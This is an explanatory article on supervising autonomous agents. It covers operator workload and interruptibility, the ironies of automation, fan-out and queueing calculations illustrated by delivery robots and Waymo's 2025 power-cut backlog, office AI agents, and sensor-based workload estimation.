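# Managing a human operator's workload and attention when supervising autonomous agents

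## The operator's job and what the automation must do for it

In supervisory control, a person, called the operator, sets goals, monitors progress and intervenes when necessary, while machines or programs, called agents, do the continuous work. Airline pilots supervise an autopilot this way, plant operators a chemical process and, more recently, office workers AI agents that handle long tasks on one instruction.

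The reference article *Supervisory control* reproduces a stricter definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop of its own. To close a loop, the computer repeatedly measures the state of the task, compares it with the goal and corrects the difference without a person intervening. Supervisory control lies between manual control, where the operator makes the corrections with levers, switches and valves, and automatic control, where the machine makes them all, as a thermostat does. One early reason for using it was that a remote gripper about to drop an object has to react faster than a distant operator can. A US National Academies history of remotely operated machines attributes this point to work by Ferrell and Sheridan in 1967.

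### One operator, ten robots

For example, an operator might supervise ten delivery robots from a desk. Each robot plans its own route along the pavements and steers around pedestrians. Occasionally a robot stops and sends a request because builders have closed the pavement or a customer's gate will not open. The operator looks through its camera, decides what it should do and lets it continue. Between requests, she watches a map, answers customers and writes up incidents.

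Her workload is the demand these tasks place on her relative to her capacity. Handling two stuck robots an hour may be light work for an experienced operator but heavy work for someone in her first week. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan put information overload first among the ten supervisory control challenges they identified for networked military forces. Watching ten camera feeds can be enough to cause it.

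Availability is narrower than workload. It means whether the operator can take up a request now, and how much that would disrupt her current task. She can have a low workload and still be unavailable, for example during the thirty seconds she spends steering robot 3 by hand across a tram line on a quiet afternoon. She can also be fully occupied for an hour with incident forms, yet able to drop them at once if a robot needs help. Software that measures only how busy she has been will misjudge her availability in both cases.

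An operator's situation awareness is her grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, she might see that robot 7 has slowed down, recognise that its battery is failing in the cold, and expect it to stop short of its depot in ten minutes. This awareness takes time to build. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described process operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation at short notice doesn't have that time, and has to make decisions with very little information.

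### Why automation can add work at the worst moment

Bainbridge wrote about plants in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something abnormal happens. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain her use of the word as meaning a solution that makes the problem bigger.

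She argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they give little thought to supporting those tasks. Manual control also depends on fine timing, which deteriorates without practice, so a once experienced operator who takes over may set the process oscillating and then need further actions to undo their own. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but this approach to automation tends to leave them less skilled and more loaded.

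Asking the operator to watch more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Alarms are therefore necessary, but too many red lights confuse people, and someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Computer advice can also add to the operator's work. Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

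The best-known case comes from aviation. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of work with crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft for its time. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener concluded that such cockpits demand less physical work but a great deal of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. He also found that workload could go up or down, and that crews spent less time looking outside in the busy airspace around an airport.

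Wiener called the pattern "clumsy automation". In *Clumsy Use of Technology*, Woods, Dekker and colleagues explain it as technology that brings new burdens along with some of the expected benefits. Their example is the flight management computer, which flies a route the crew has programmed. During the cruise, the computer needs almost nothing from the crew, who have little else to do. Near the airport, a controller may assign a different runway, and the crew has to reprogram the computer while preparing to land. A review of a 1995 paper, printed in Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck*, says the system "makes life easy when there's nothing to do anyway" and then creates work that simpler aircraft never did.

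The ten robots can behave in the same way. On a dry morning they need the operator twice an hour. When heavy rain blurs their cameras, all ten slow down and, within the same minute, send her requests to confirm their routes, just as customers start to call. The automation therefore adds to her work when she is already busy, after saving her work when she had time to do it.

Wiener relied on pilots' opinions and experiences, so his study is good evidence that crews noticed the pattern but weak evidence of how much work it added. An older National Academies study of air traffic control also warned that most knowledge of how people interact with automation came from cockpits. Later research has partly filled that gap. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws on a wider range of simulated tasks and describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when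 all goes well but also increases dependence on it, so failures may do more damage. The psychologist Mica Endsley called a related finding the automation conundrum: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to have the information they need to take over.

More reliable robots would send the operator fewer requests, but the operator would be less prepared for each one. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review of three domains, found that the technology had become faster and more dependable but Bainbridge's ironies persisted.

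### Two duties of the automation

If the operator cannot be attentive all the time, the automation has to help manage her attention. It must fit its demands to her availability. It must also alert her, early enough to be useful, when something important has changed or when it is nearing a performance limit. A performance limit is the edge of the conditions in which the automation does its task acceptably.

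Both duties go back to research that treats automation as a member of a team. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to the habit of blaming failures on human error. They argued that many systems work only because resourceful people make up for "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents". They asked designers to build in two properties from the beginning. Observability lets people see what an agent is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability lets people redirect the agent fluently when they see a need. The duty to report limits and changes applies observability to the automation itself. Fluent redirection also bears on the other duty, since a correction that takes many steps is of little use to an operator who has only seconds to act.

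*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) made both duties explicit. Members of a human team enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together. The agreement includes telling the others when one can no longer do one's part, so a machine that fails silently breaks it.

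In their example, ice makes one of an aircraft's wings lift less than the other, and the autopilot corrects for the difference. The aircraft flies level, so the crew notices nothing. As the ice builds up, the correction grows until the autopilot nears the limit of its authority, the largest correction it is able or allowed to make. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft pulls to one side. Bainbridge had described the same mechanism in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it until the trend is beyond control. A delivery robot with a dragging wheel would hide the fault in the same way, adding power on that side and driving straight until climbing a steep kerb took more power than the motor had.

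The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues thought this inadequate because a rigid threshold that ignores context usually trips too late, or so early that the agent interrupts constantly. For example, a dragging wheel matters much more at the foot of a hill than on flat pavement.

The duty to fit demands to availability comes from their challenge of cost control. Coordination takes time and energy, and every member of the team has to help keep both to a minimum. They described an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to check, which used his own attention to manage a subordinate's. To spare people this work, agents would have to model what the human is doing and whether she is struggling, and read signals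 such as pauses and rapid pacing.

Good human crews already adjust to each other's workload. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes airline training that teaches pilots to watch a partner's workload and mental state and to offer more help when the partner becomes overloaded. In an abnormal situation, the captain may hand the first officer both the flying and the radio to have time for a checklist or a change of destination.

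Klein and colleagues pointed out that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it becomes to predict, and that operators may then hesitate to adapt their own habits to it. For example, if robots hold back messages when they estimate that the operator is busy, a silent robot may be fine or may be holding back a message. The robots' adaptation therefore has to follow rules that the operator knows and can check.

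### From principles to written requirements

For years these ideas stayed in research papers. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) found in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* that programme managers and engineers of military systems were largely unfamiliar with them. The team, most of it at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, screened 76 papers, summarised 39 of them and rewrote the advice in the language of engineering specifications. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) published the resulting list of general requirements, with instructions for applying them, in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. The table shows the requirements most relevant to the two duties.

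| What the guide requires of the automation | What that could mean for the ten robots |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the operator is interruptible, and interrupt only when appropriate | A question about a parcel label waits while she steers another robot over a crossing |
| Keep a model of the operator's work | The software tracks which step of an incident report she has reached |
| Sense the demand on the operator and adjust to it | When rain stops six robots at once, the software works out detours for her to review |
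| Direct attention early enough for effective intervention | A battery warning arrives while a charging point is still within reach |
| Tell the operator when abilities do not match the task | A robot with worn brakes reports, before setting off, that it cannot manage a steep street |

The guide illustrates interruptibility with an automated assistant in a life-critical process. If the operator misses a critical step, the assistant alerts her immediately, even though she is busy. If new sensor information arrives, the assistant waits two minutes, until the process is complete. When to interrupt depends on both the urgency of the information and the operator's availability.

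The guide also cites the research behind its requirements. It credits Christoffersen and Woods for the requirements to direct attention to relevant changes and to provide displays that a person can scan quickly under time pressure. It credits Klein and colleagues for the requirement to interpret signals of the human's status and intentions. It cites a 2005 paper by David Woods, who had co-written both of the earlier works, for interruptibility and for the mismatch between abilities and task.

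McDermott and colleagues warn against copying the list into a contract. The requirements are deliberately general, some combine several ideas, and they may contradict each other, because no single system has to meet them all. For example, one requirement is to alert the operator to behaviour that deviates from normal, and another is to interrupt only when appropriate. A robot that takes a strange detour while the operator is busy cannot always meet both.

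Engineers have to settle such conflicts for each system, and the guide's method is to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, with questions such as when they last knew that they were overloaded and had to ask for help. For the robots, a tailored requirement might be to hold every non-urgent request while the operator steers by hand, for at most two minutes. That version states a condition and a deadline, so somebody can test it. (The guide includes a separate interview for evaluating an existing design.)

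Even a well-tailored requirement does not settle how a machine should judge whether a person can be interrupted. The 2022 National Academies report still listed much of this as a research need. It called for methods to manage workload spikes and avoid untimely interruptions when control passes between people and automation, to manage several AI systems that each run at a different level of automation, and to regain situation awareness quickly after a period of high automation. It added that making automation more transparent helps only once the operator is looking at it. An operator watching robot 3 will not see even a perfect display of robot 7's battery. The two duties therefore depend on each other, because reporting a limit also interrupts the operator.

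AI agents that work through language raise the same questions again. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) list the choices such an agent faces: to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. They note that repeated approval requests burden the user, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

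A designer first has to decide how many robots to assign to the operator. Engineers call the number she can supervise the fan-out, and better scheduling can't help if she has more robots than that. The software then needs an estimate of how busy she is and a way to shift work when she is overloaded. It can use that estimate to decide whether a robot should ask her a question, search for the answer itself or act without one, and whether a question should interrupt her now or wait. The robots also have to detect when they are nearing their limits and warn her before they reach them. Some warnings will lead to a handover of control and others will go unanswered, so each robot needs a safe action it can take on its own. The system has to report changes of mode, plan or software separately, since these can change how a robot behaves even when nothing is faulty. Finally, the designer has to test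 the whole system with real operators, in both wet and dry weather.

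## Calculating how many agents one person can supervise

A designer can calculate how many agents one operator can supervise, called the fan-out (FO), from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to an agent before she can leave it alone again.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

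Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* explains neglect time using the example of a simple robot. Its user gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until a tree or rock stops it. On average, the longer the user ignores it, the slower its progress towards the target. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable rate of progress, and neglect time is how long the user can ignore the robot before its progress falls below that rate.

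A robot's neglect time depends on its surroundings and its user. More densely packed rocks, for example, shorten it. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often saw a robot heading into a dead end and stepped in before the robot had detected any problem. Users who distrust a robot intervene even sooner. Engineers who measure neglect time with nobody watching may therefore get a longer figure than operators will allow in practice.

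The formula for fan-out follows from one cycle of work. An agent runs alone for NT minutes and then takes IT minutes of the operator's time. The share of her time that it uses, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand (RAD), is

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

Fan-out is one divided by that share:

FO = 1 / RAD = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the agent that she is serving at the moment. While it has her attention, NT / IT others can run.

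Suppose the ten delivery robots now work in a district full of building sites, where each runs for 20 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of help. Each robot uses 7% of the operator's time, and the fan-out is 20 / 1.5 + 1, or about 14. She could supervise that many only if each robot needed help exactly when she finished with the previous one, and she would have no time left for customers or incident reports.

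Under the formula, fan-out rises when neglect time is longer or interaction time is shorter. Olsen and Goodrich warn that changing one can affect the other. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the user more time than the robot saves. Driving more slowly also lengthens neglect time, since the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it delays the robot's task.

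Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking. An observer cannot tell whether someone staring at a map is planning or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore propose measuring fan-out directly, by giving users more robots than they can handle and counting at intervals how many are working acceptably. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure fan-out and how long a robot stays active, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort.

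Interaction time also grows with the size of the team. The operator has to remember what each robot was doing and which mode it was in, so an interaction time measured with one robot will be too low for ten. Sometimes the task limits how many robots are useful, even though the operator could supervise more. A third robot adds nothing when there are only two targets, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way.

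### Adding the time that agents spend waiting

Real requests overlap, and operators miss some of them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a term for this to the formula. (UAVs are uncrewed aircraft.) Their waiting time, WT, is the time that a vehicle spends below the acceptable level before the operator starts to help it. It includes waits in the queue, while she deals with another vehicle, and waits caused by lost situation awareness, when she has not noticed that the vehicle needs her. The formula becomes

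FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the delivery robots wait 2.5 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 14 to 20 / 4 + 1, which is 6.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this on 12 people, mostly military officers or officer trainees, none of whom had operational experience with UAVs. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped.

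More help from the software did not always let operators supervise more aircraft. One version highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended schedule changes. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing aircraft that needed attention immediately, and their calculated capacity fell below the four aircraft they were supervising. A more automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but operators' loss of awareness still contributed to a 36% drop in calculated capacity.

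The experiment is better evidence that unnoticed requests matter than of the size of their effect, because only three people used each version of the software. The software also recorded lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so it may have counted some silent thinking as failure to notice.

The corrected formula is also flawed, because it treats waiting time as though it occupied the operator. That is reasonable for waits caused by lost awareness, since she is helping no robot during them. But if robot 7 is in the queue while she serves robot 3, the formula counts that minute twice, as robot 7's waiting time and as robot 3's interaction time. Waiting time also depends on the number of robots, which is the quantity the designer is trying to calculate. The practical course is to choose a team size, measure or simulate the waits at that size,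 and use the formula to check the choice. Cummings and Mitchell offered it as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

Both formulas assume that agents are identical and work independently, which is true of few real fleets. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation in which one operator supervises aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles at the same time, and a single average interaction time describes such a mix poorly. The formulas also have no separate term for the effort of switching. An operator who switches to another robot needs time to recall where it was going and why. Cummings and Mitchell counted this time as part of the interaction and could not separate it from the rest, because their software tracked cursor movements and the use of controls. These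 showed when an operator was working on a particular aircraft but not when she had reoriented herself. The formulas also don't measure the quality of the operator's answers, so she could raise her fan-out by approving every request without reading it.

### The operator as a server with a queue

A designer can use queueing theory to calculate how long robots will wait for the operator's attention. The designer models the operator as the server and the robots' requests as the queue. The operator's utilisation is the share of her time she spends serving those requests.

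Ten robots that each ask every 20 minutes send 30 requests an hour. At 1.5 minutes each, the answers take 45 minutes, so her utilisation is 75%. It might seem that with a quarter of every hour free she could answer everyone promptly. She can't, because requests arrive at random: sometimes four come within two minutes, and sometimes none comes for ten. In the simplest model, with independent random arrivals and answers that vary in length in a similar way, the mean wait before she starts on a request is

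mean wait = IT × U / (1 − U)

where U is utilisation. Here that gives 1.5 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 4.5 minutes, three times as long as the answer itself. If every answer took exactly 1.5 minutes, the mean wait would be half as long. Unpredictable answers are expensive even when their average length stays the same.

The wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply:

| Utilisation | Mean wait for a 1.5-minute answer |
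|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 70% | 3.5 minutes |
| 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 80% | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 minutes |

If the requests double, 60 an hour arrive and she can answer only 40. Utilisation is 150%, and the backlog grows by 20 requests an hour. After two hours, a new request waits an hour.

This applies to agents that keep working and sending requests while earlier ones are unanswered, as a software agent might when it collects approvals for later steps. But a delivery robot that reaches a closed pavement stops and sends no new request until the operator has dealt with the old one, so ten such robots can never have more than ten requests outstanding.

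If each robot runs for 20 minutes after it is free to go, the operator's utilisation is 65% and the mean wait is 1.7 minutes. If the running time halves to 10 minutes, utilisation rises to 93% and the mean wait to 4.6 minutes. The backlog does not grow without limit, but on average only about six of the ten robots are moving, down from between eight and nine, and a manager who looks only at the length of the queue would miss most of that loss.

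### How firm is the 70% limit?

A common guideline is to keep the operator's utilisation near or below 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite three studies in support and report that performance degrades significantly above 70%. In one of these studies, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and the researchers proposed 70% busy time as a threshold for predicting such a decline.

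That evidence supports 70% only as a rule of thumb, because an experiment with three team sizes can show that the largest was too large but can't locate the point at which performance began to fall. The operators were also doing a military task in a simulator. Someone who approves invoices might cope with more, and someone who steers robots over tram lines might cope with less. Queueing theory gives a separate reason for caution, since waits lengthen quickly beyond 70%, but they don't jump suddenly at that point.

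Utilisation is also a crude measure, because it counts a minute spent clicking "confirm" the same as a minute spent working out why a robot has turned round. It can even fall when things go wrong. In the UAV experiment, time lost because an operator had failed to notice a problem would have counted as idle time. Keeping utilisation below 70% does not ensure that operators stay alert, because people also lose awareness when they are bored.

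With that caution, a designer can still use the 70% limit to decide how many robots to assign. If the robots stop and wait for help, and each runs for 20 minutes between requests, eleven would bring the operator to 70%. If each runs for only 10 minutes, the number falls to six, so the designer has to decide which running time to plan for. If customers and incident reports take another fifth of the operator's time, she could supervise about seven robots within the limit, even with 20 minutes between requests. All of these numbers are well below the fourteen from the first formula.

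### When every agent asks at once

So far the robots have requested help independently of each other, but heavy rain could stop all ten at once. The operator would then need 15 minutes to answer them. The last robot would wait 13.5 minutes and the average robot 6.75. If nothing else happened that hour, her utilisation would be only 25%, yet the robots would wait longer than they would with random requests at 75% utilisation.

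Sharing work between operators reduces delays from random peaks in requests. If two operators shared a queue from twenty robots and were each busy 75% of the time, a request would wait 1.9 minutes on average, compared with 4.5 minutes with separate queues, because one operator can often help while the other is busy. Sharing doesn't help in this way when a single cause stops every robot in the city, because both operators are then busy.

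A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a backlog of requests from Waymo's driverless taxis to its remote assistants, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark across major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car occasionally sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and these requests spiked. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

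Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* described cars that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some of them blocking other Waymo cars. A waiting car could therefore create more work. If car A blocks car B, an assistant who answers B first achieves nothing, and B still needs help later. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays compound beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. He labelled this as speculation and also considered failed wireless links and cars rejecting the assistants' advice as possible causes. Waymo has since confirmed the spike in requests and the backlog. Its account doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of assistants on duty, so outsiders cannot work out how much difference better sorting would have made.

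Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. But a request that takes an assistant a few seconds per car adds up to a lot of work when thousands of crossings trigger it in one day. During the outage, the company paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

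The software change deals with the cause of the problem. Hiring enough assistants for the worst afternoon of the year would leave most of them idle on all the others. If one piece of information answers the same question for every car, nobody has to answer it car by car. The delivery company could likewise let the operator confirm once that all ten robots should take the covered route, though a wrong answer would then affect all ten. A backlog is also much less harmful if each car parks safely while it waits.

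Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives the latest ratio the company has published. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents (here, people) were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 cars. This is three times the fan-out in the delivery example. The ratio may have changed since. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service by September and noted that the company keeps exact fleet sizes secret.

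The ratio is a poor measure of how busy the assistants are without the number of requests. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven disclosed it. As a rough calculation, if each answer took one minute and all the cars were on the road, an assistant with 43 cars would reach the 70% utilisation limit at about one request per car per hour. A car that needed confirmation at two dark junctions in an hour would exceed that rate.

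### AI agents in the office

Office workers can run far more AI agents than they can promptly answer, because an agent waiting for a reply usually holds up only its own task, whereas a waiting robotaxi can block a street.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, compared the hours worked by agents and employees at the company that makes the AI model Claude. By August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. This ratio is not a measure of fan-out. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the agents' hours include those of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts on its own, and exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. The study calculated employees' hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week. An employee who starts one agent that starts five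 helpers has six agents at work but may need to respond to only one.

The study's figure for waiting is more relevant to fan-out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. That much waiting would be disastrous in a fleet of vehicles. For comparison, the delivery robots with doubled demand would spend about 28% of their time waiting.

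In an office, an idle agent need not be a loss. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and when several are waiting, the employee always has something ready to review. To keep them all working, she would have to be free almost whenever one finished, which would waste her time, and her time costs more than theirs. An agent may also be waiting because she is in a meeting or has decided that its question isn't urgent. The useful measure is whether important work arrives late, which the 80% figure doesn't show.

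Interaction time also depends on how much of the agents' output the operator chooses to check. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein, the estimate was 26 hours a week for legal and policy staff and 424 hours a week for engineers and researchers. Since a week has only 168 hours, the engineers and researchers evidently do not read it all. A short interaction time can therefore result from either a good interface or a careless review.

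Employees have responded by building tools to watch their agents and having agents review other agents. The study calls this "meta-work". It rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and reached 29% in the infrastructure team. The fan-out formula omits this work because it serves no particular agent, but it uses the same hours. The percentages are rough because they come from an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. They are also shares of sessions, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) presents the 22% as a share of employees' time.

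Anthropic sells the agents it studied and has not released the raw data. Outside researchers quoted in the press questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. The company had also tripled in size within a year, and that growth alone could have lengthened waits and added meetings. But the findings on waiting and meta-work do not make the product look good, and they fit what queueing theory predicts when agents become faster and the people who answer them do not.

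The study measured the agents' time more closely than the strain on the people supervising them. A 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers found that those who had to oversee AI more closely reported more mental fatigue. Respondents judged both the oversight and the fatigue themselves, and a tired person may find the same amount of checking more burdensome, so fatigue could partly explain the answers about oversight. Reported fatigue also doesn't show that someone missed a request or approved a bad one. The survey gives a company reason to look at how its staff work with agents, but to find out how many agents are too many, the company would have to time how quickly its staff respond to agents and count their mistakes.

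## Estimating how busy the operator is and shifting work in response

Fan-out is calculated from averages, but an operator's workload changes from minute to minute. Software that estimates how busy she is at each moment could take over some of her tasks when she has too many and return them when she has time, which engineers call adaptive automation. The choice to take over tasks can be based on her workload over the past few minutes, but when to ask her a question depends on whether she is free at that moment.

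### Where the estimate comes from

| Evidence | What it measures | Delay | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model (open requests, deadlines) | The demand that known tasks place on her | Almost none | Work that the software has no record of |
| Behaviour (typing, gaze, speech, calendar) | What she is doing or has planned | Seconds; a calendar gives advance notice | Silent thought, cancelled meetings |
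| Physiology (brain activity, heart rate, pupil size) | How her body responds to the load | About a second for pupils, half a minute or more for heart rate | Stress, movement, changes of light |
| Self-report | How loaded she feels | Until the next question or the end of the task | Memory, reluctance to admit trouble |

A task model is the cheapest of these methods because it needs no sensors. The dispatch software already has the number of open requests, how long they usually take and when they are due. If four open requests each take 1.5 minutes and are all due within five minutes, the operator has six minutes of work to do in five.

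Counting minutes misses conflicts between tasks. The psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people have several partly separate pools of attention, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. The operator can listen to a customer while she watches a robot cross a road, but she can't properly watch two crossings at once. A task model can account for this by scoring each task separately for seeing, hearing, speaking, thinking and moving. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a modelling program that does this, IMPRINT Pro, in which a conversation might score 4.0 for speech. The program combines the scores of all current tasks and treats a total of 60 or more as overload.

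A microphone would pick up a conversation with a colleague who stops at the operator's desk, which the task model does not include. Eye tracking can also help. *Adaptive Automation*, a review by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), describes a simulated air traffic control study in which some eye measures identified the controller's current task and others tracked workload, but none did both. Another method is to give the operator a minor extra task, such as watching a gauge, and treat mistakes on it as a sign that the main work has used up her attention. In the delivery office, the time she takes to acknowledge a routine message could serve the same purpose.

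Physiological measures can detect effort that doesn't show in what the operator types. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), a chest strap records the heartbeat, and a camera records the pupils, which widen with mental effort. All of these signals also respond to things other than effort. O'Hara and Higgins list emotion, speaking and the surroundings among the possible disturbances.

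The standard questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) calls it unsuitable for adjusting automation in real time because people usually fill it in afterwards. Short questions during the work are quicker but interrupt it. In Adams and colleagues' trials, an experimenter asked for ratings about every ten minutes. On one shift, a distraction prevented the only rating due when estimated workload was high.

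No instrument measures workload directly, so researchers compare workload estimates with people's own reports or a task model's predictions. A reported accuracy is the rate at which an estimate agrees with another imperfect measure, so nobody can give one typical accuracy for each kind of evidence.

### Sensors in four offices

Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. A computer asked each of them about twice an hour to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). The rating was 5 in 215 of 672 cases, or 32%. That count includes 54 prompts that the person heard but didn't answer, nearly always because of a phone call or a guest.

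The researchers then simulated the sensors by having people go through the recordings and note what simple devices could have registered, such as an open door, a voice or a phone in use. A statistical model built on these notes separated the 5s from all other ratings with 82.4% accuracy. Forty people who watched the recordings were 76.9% accurate. A rule that never predicted a 5 would have been right 68% of the time, so the model cut the error rate from 32% to about 18%.

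The human observers were strangers to the administrators, and a colleague who knew their habits might have done better. Human note-takers also make fewer mistakes than a microphone in a noisy room. Fogarty's *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* describes later work that put real sensors in offices.

The recordings also show that keyboard activity alone is a poor measure of how busy someone is. While in the office, the administrators typed 23% of the time and used the mouse 20% of the time, but they talked 33% of the time and handled papers 28% of the time. A system that assumed people were free whenever their keyboards were idle would often have interrupted a conversation.

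### What a detector that is right 80% of the time gets wrong

Suppose the delivery operator is busy 30% of the time, and a detector is right 80% of the time whether she is busy or free. Over 1,000 checks, its verdicts would come out like this:

| Verdict | Operator is busy | Operator is free | Share of these verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| "Busy" | 240 | 140 | 37% |

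If messages were sent only when the detector classified the operator as free, about one in ten would reach her while she was busy, compared with three in ten without a detector. But more than a third of the messages held back because the detector classified her as busy would be ones she had time to read.

The same detector does worse on a rainy afternoon. If the operator is busy 70% of the time, it labels her free in 380 of 1,000 checks, and 140 of those labels are wrong. The share of messages that reach her while she is busy rises from 10% to 37%. A figure measured over ordinary days therefore overstates how well the detector will protect her on the busiest ones.

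Combining sources helps if their errors are independent. In the original case, if the software sent messages only when two such detectors both judged the operator free, only 2.6% of those messages would reach her while she was busy. However, the software would pass over 36% of the moments when she was free. In practice the errors often coincide. Stress raises both heart rate and breathing rate, so two sensors on the same chest strap can be wrong together. A task model and a microphone are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

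### Estimating each component of workload

A single workload score can show that the operator needs relief, but not what kind. Jamison Heard and Julie Adams developed an algorithm that separately estimates cognitive, auditory, visual, speech and physical workload. In the setup Adams and colleagues describe, the operator wears a chest strap that records heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picks up the rate, pitch and loudness of speech, while a meter measures the noise in the room.

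For most measurements, the software takes the last 30 seconds of data and calculates the average, how much the values varied and whether they were rising or falling. A separate neural network for each component, a program that learns patterns from examples, turns these features into an estimate. The software updates the cognitive, auditory and physical estimates every five seconds. It then combines the components, weighted equally, into an overall figure, where 25 or less counts as underload and 60 or more as overload.

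If an operator's speech and hearing are near their limits but their eyes are free, a robot's question can appear on the screen instead of as a spoken alert. Heard and colleagues tested such a system in 2020 on people supervising one simulated aircraft, with tracking, monitoring, fuel management and radio tasks spread over several monitors around a table. The system used live workload estimates to choose how much to automate and how to present information, and overall performance improved.

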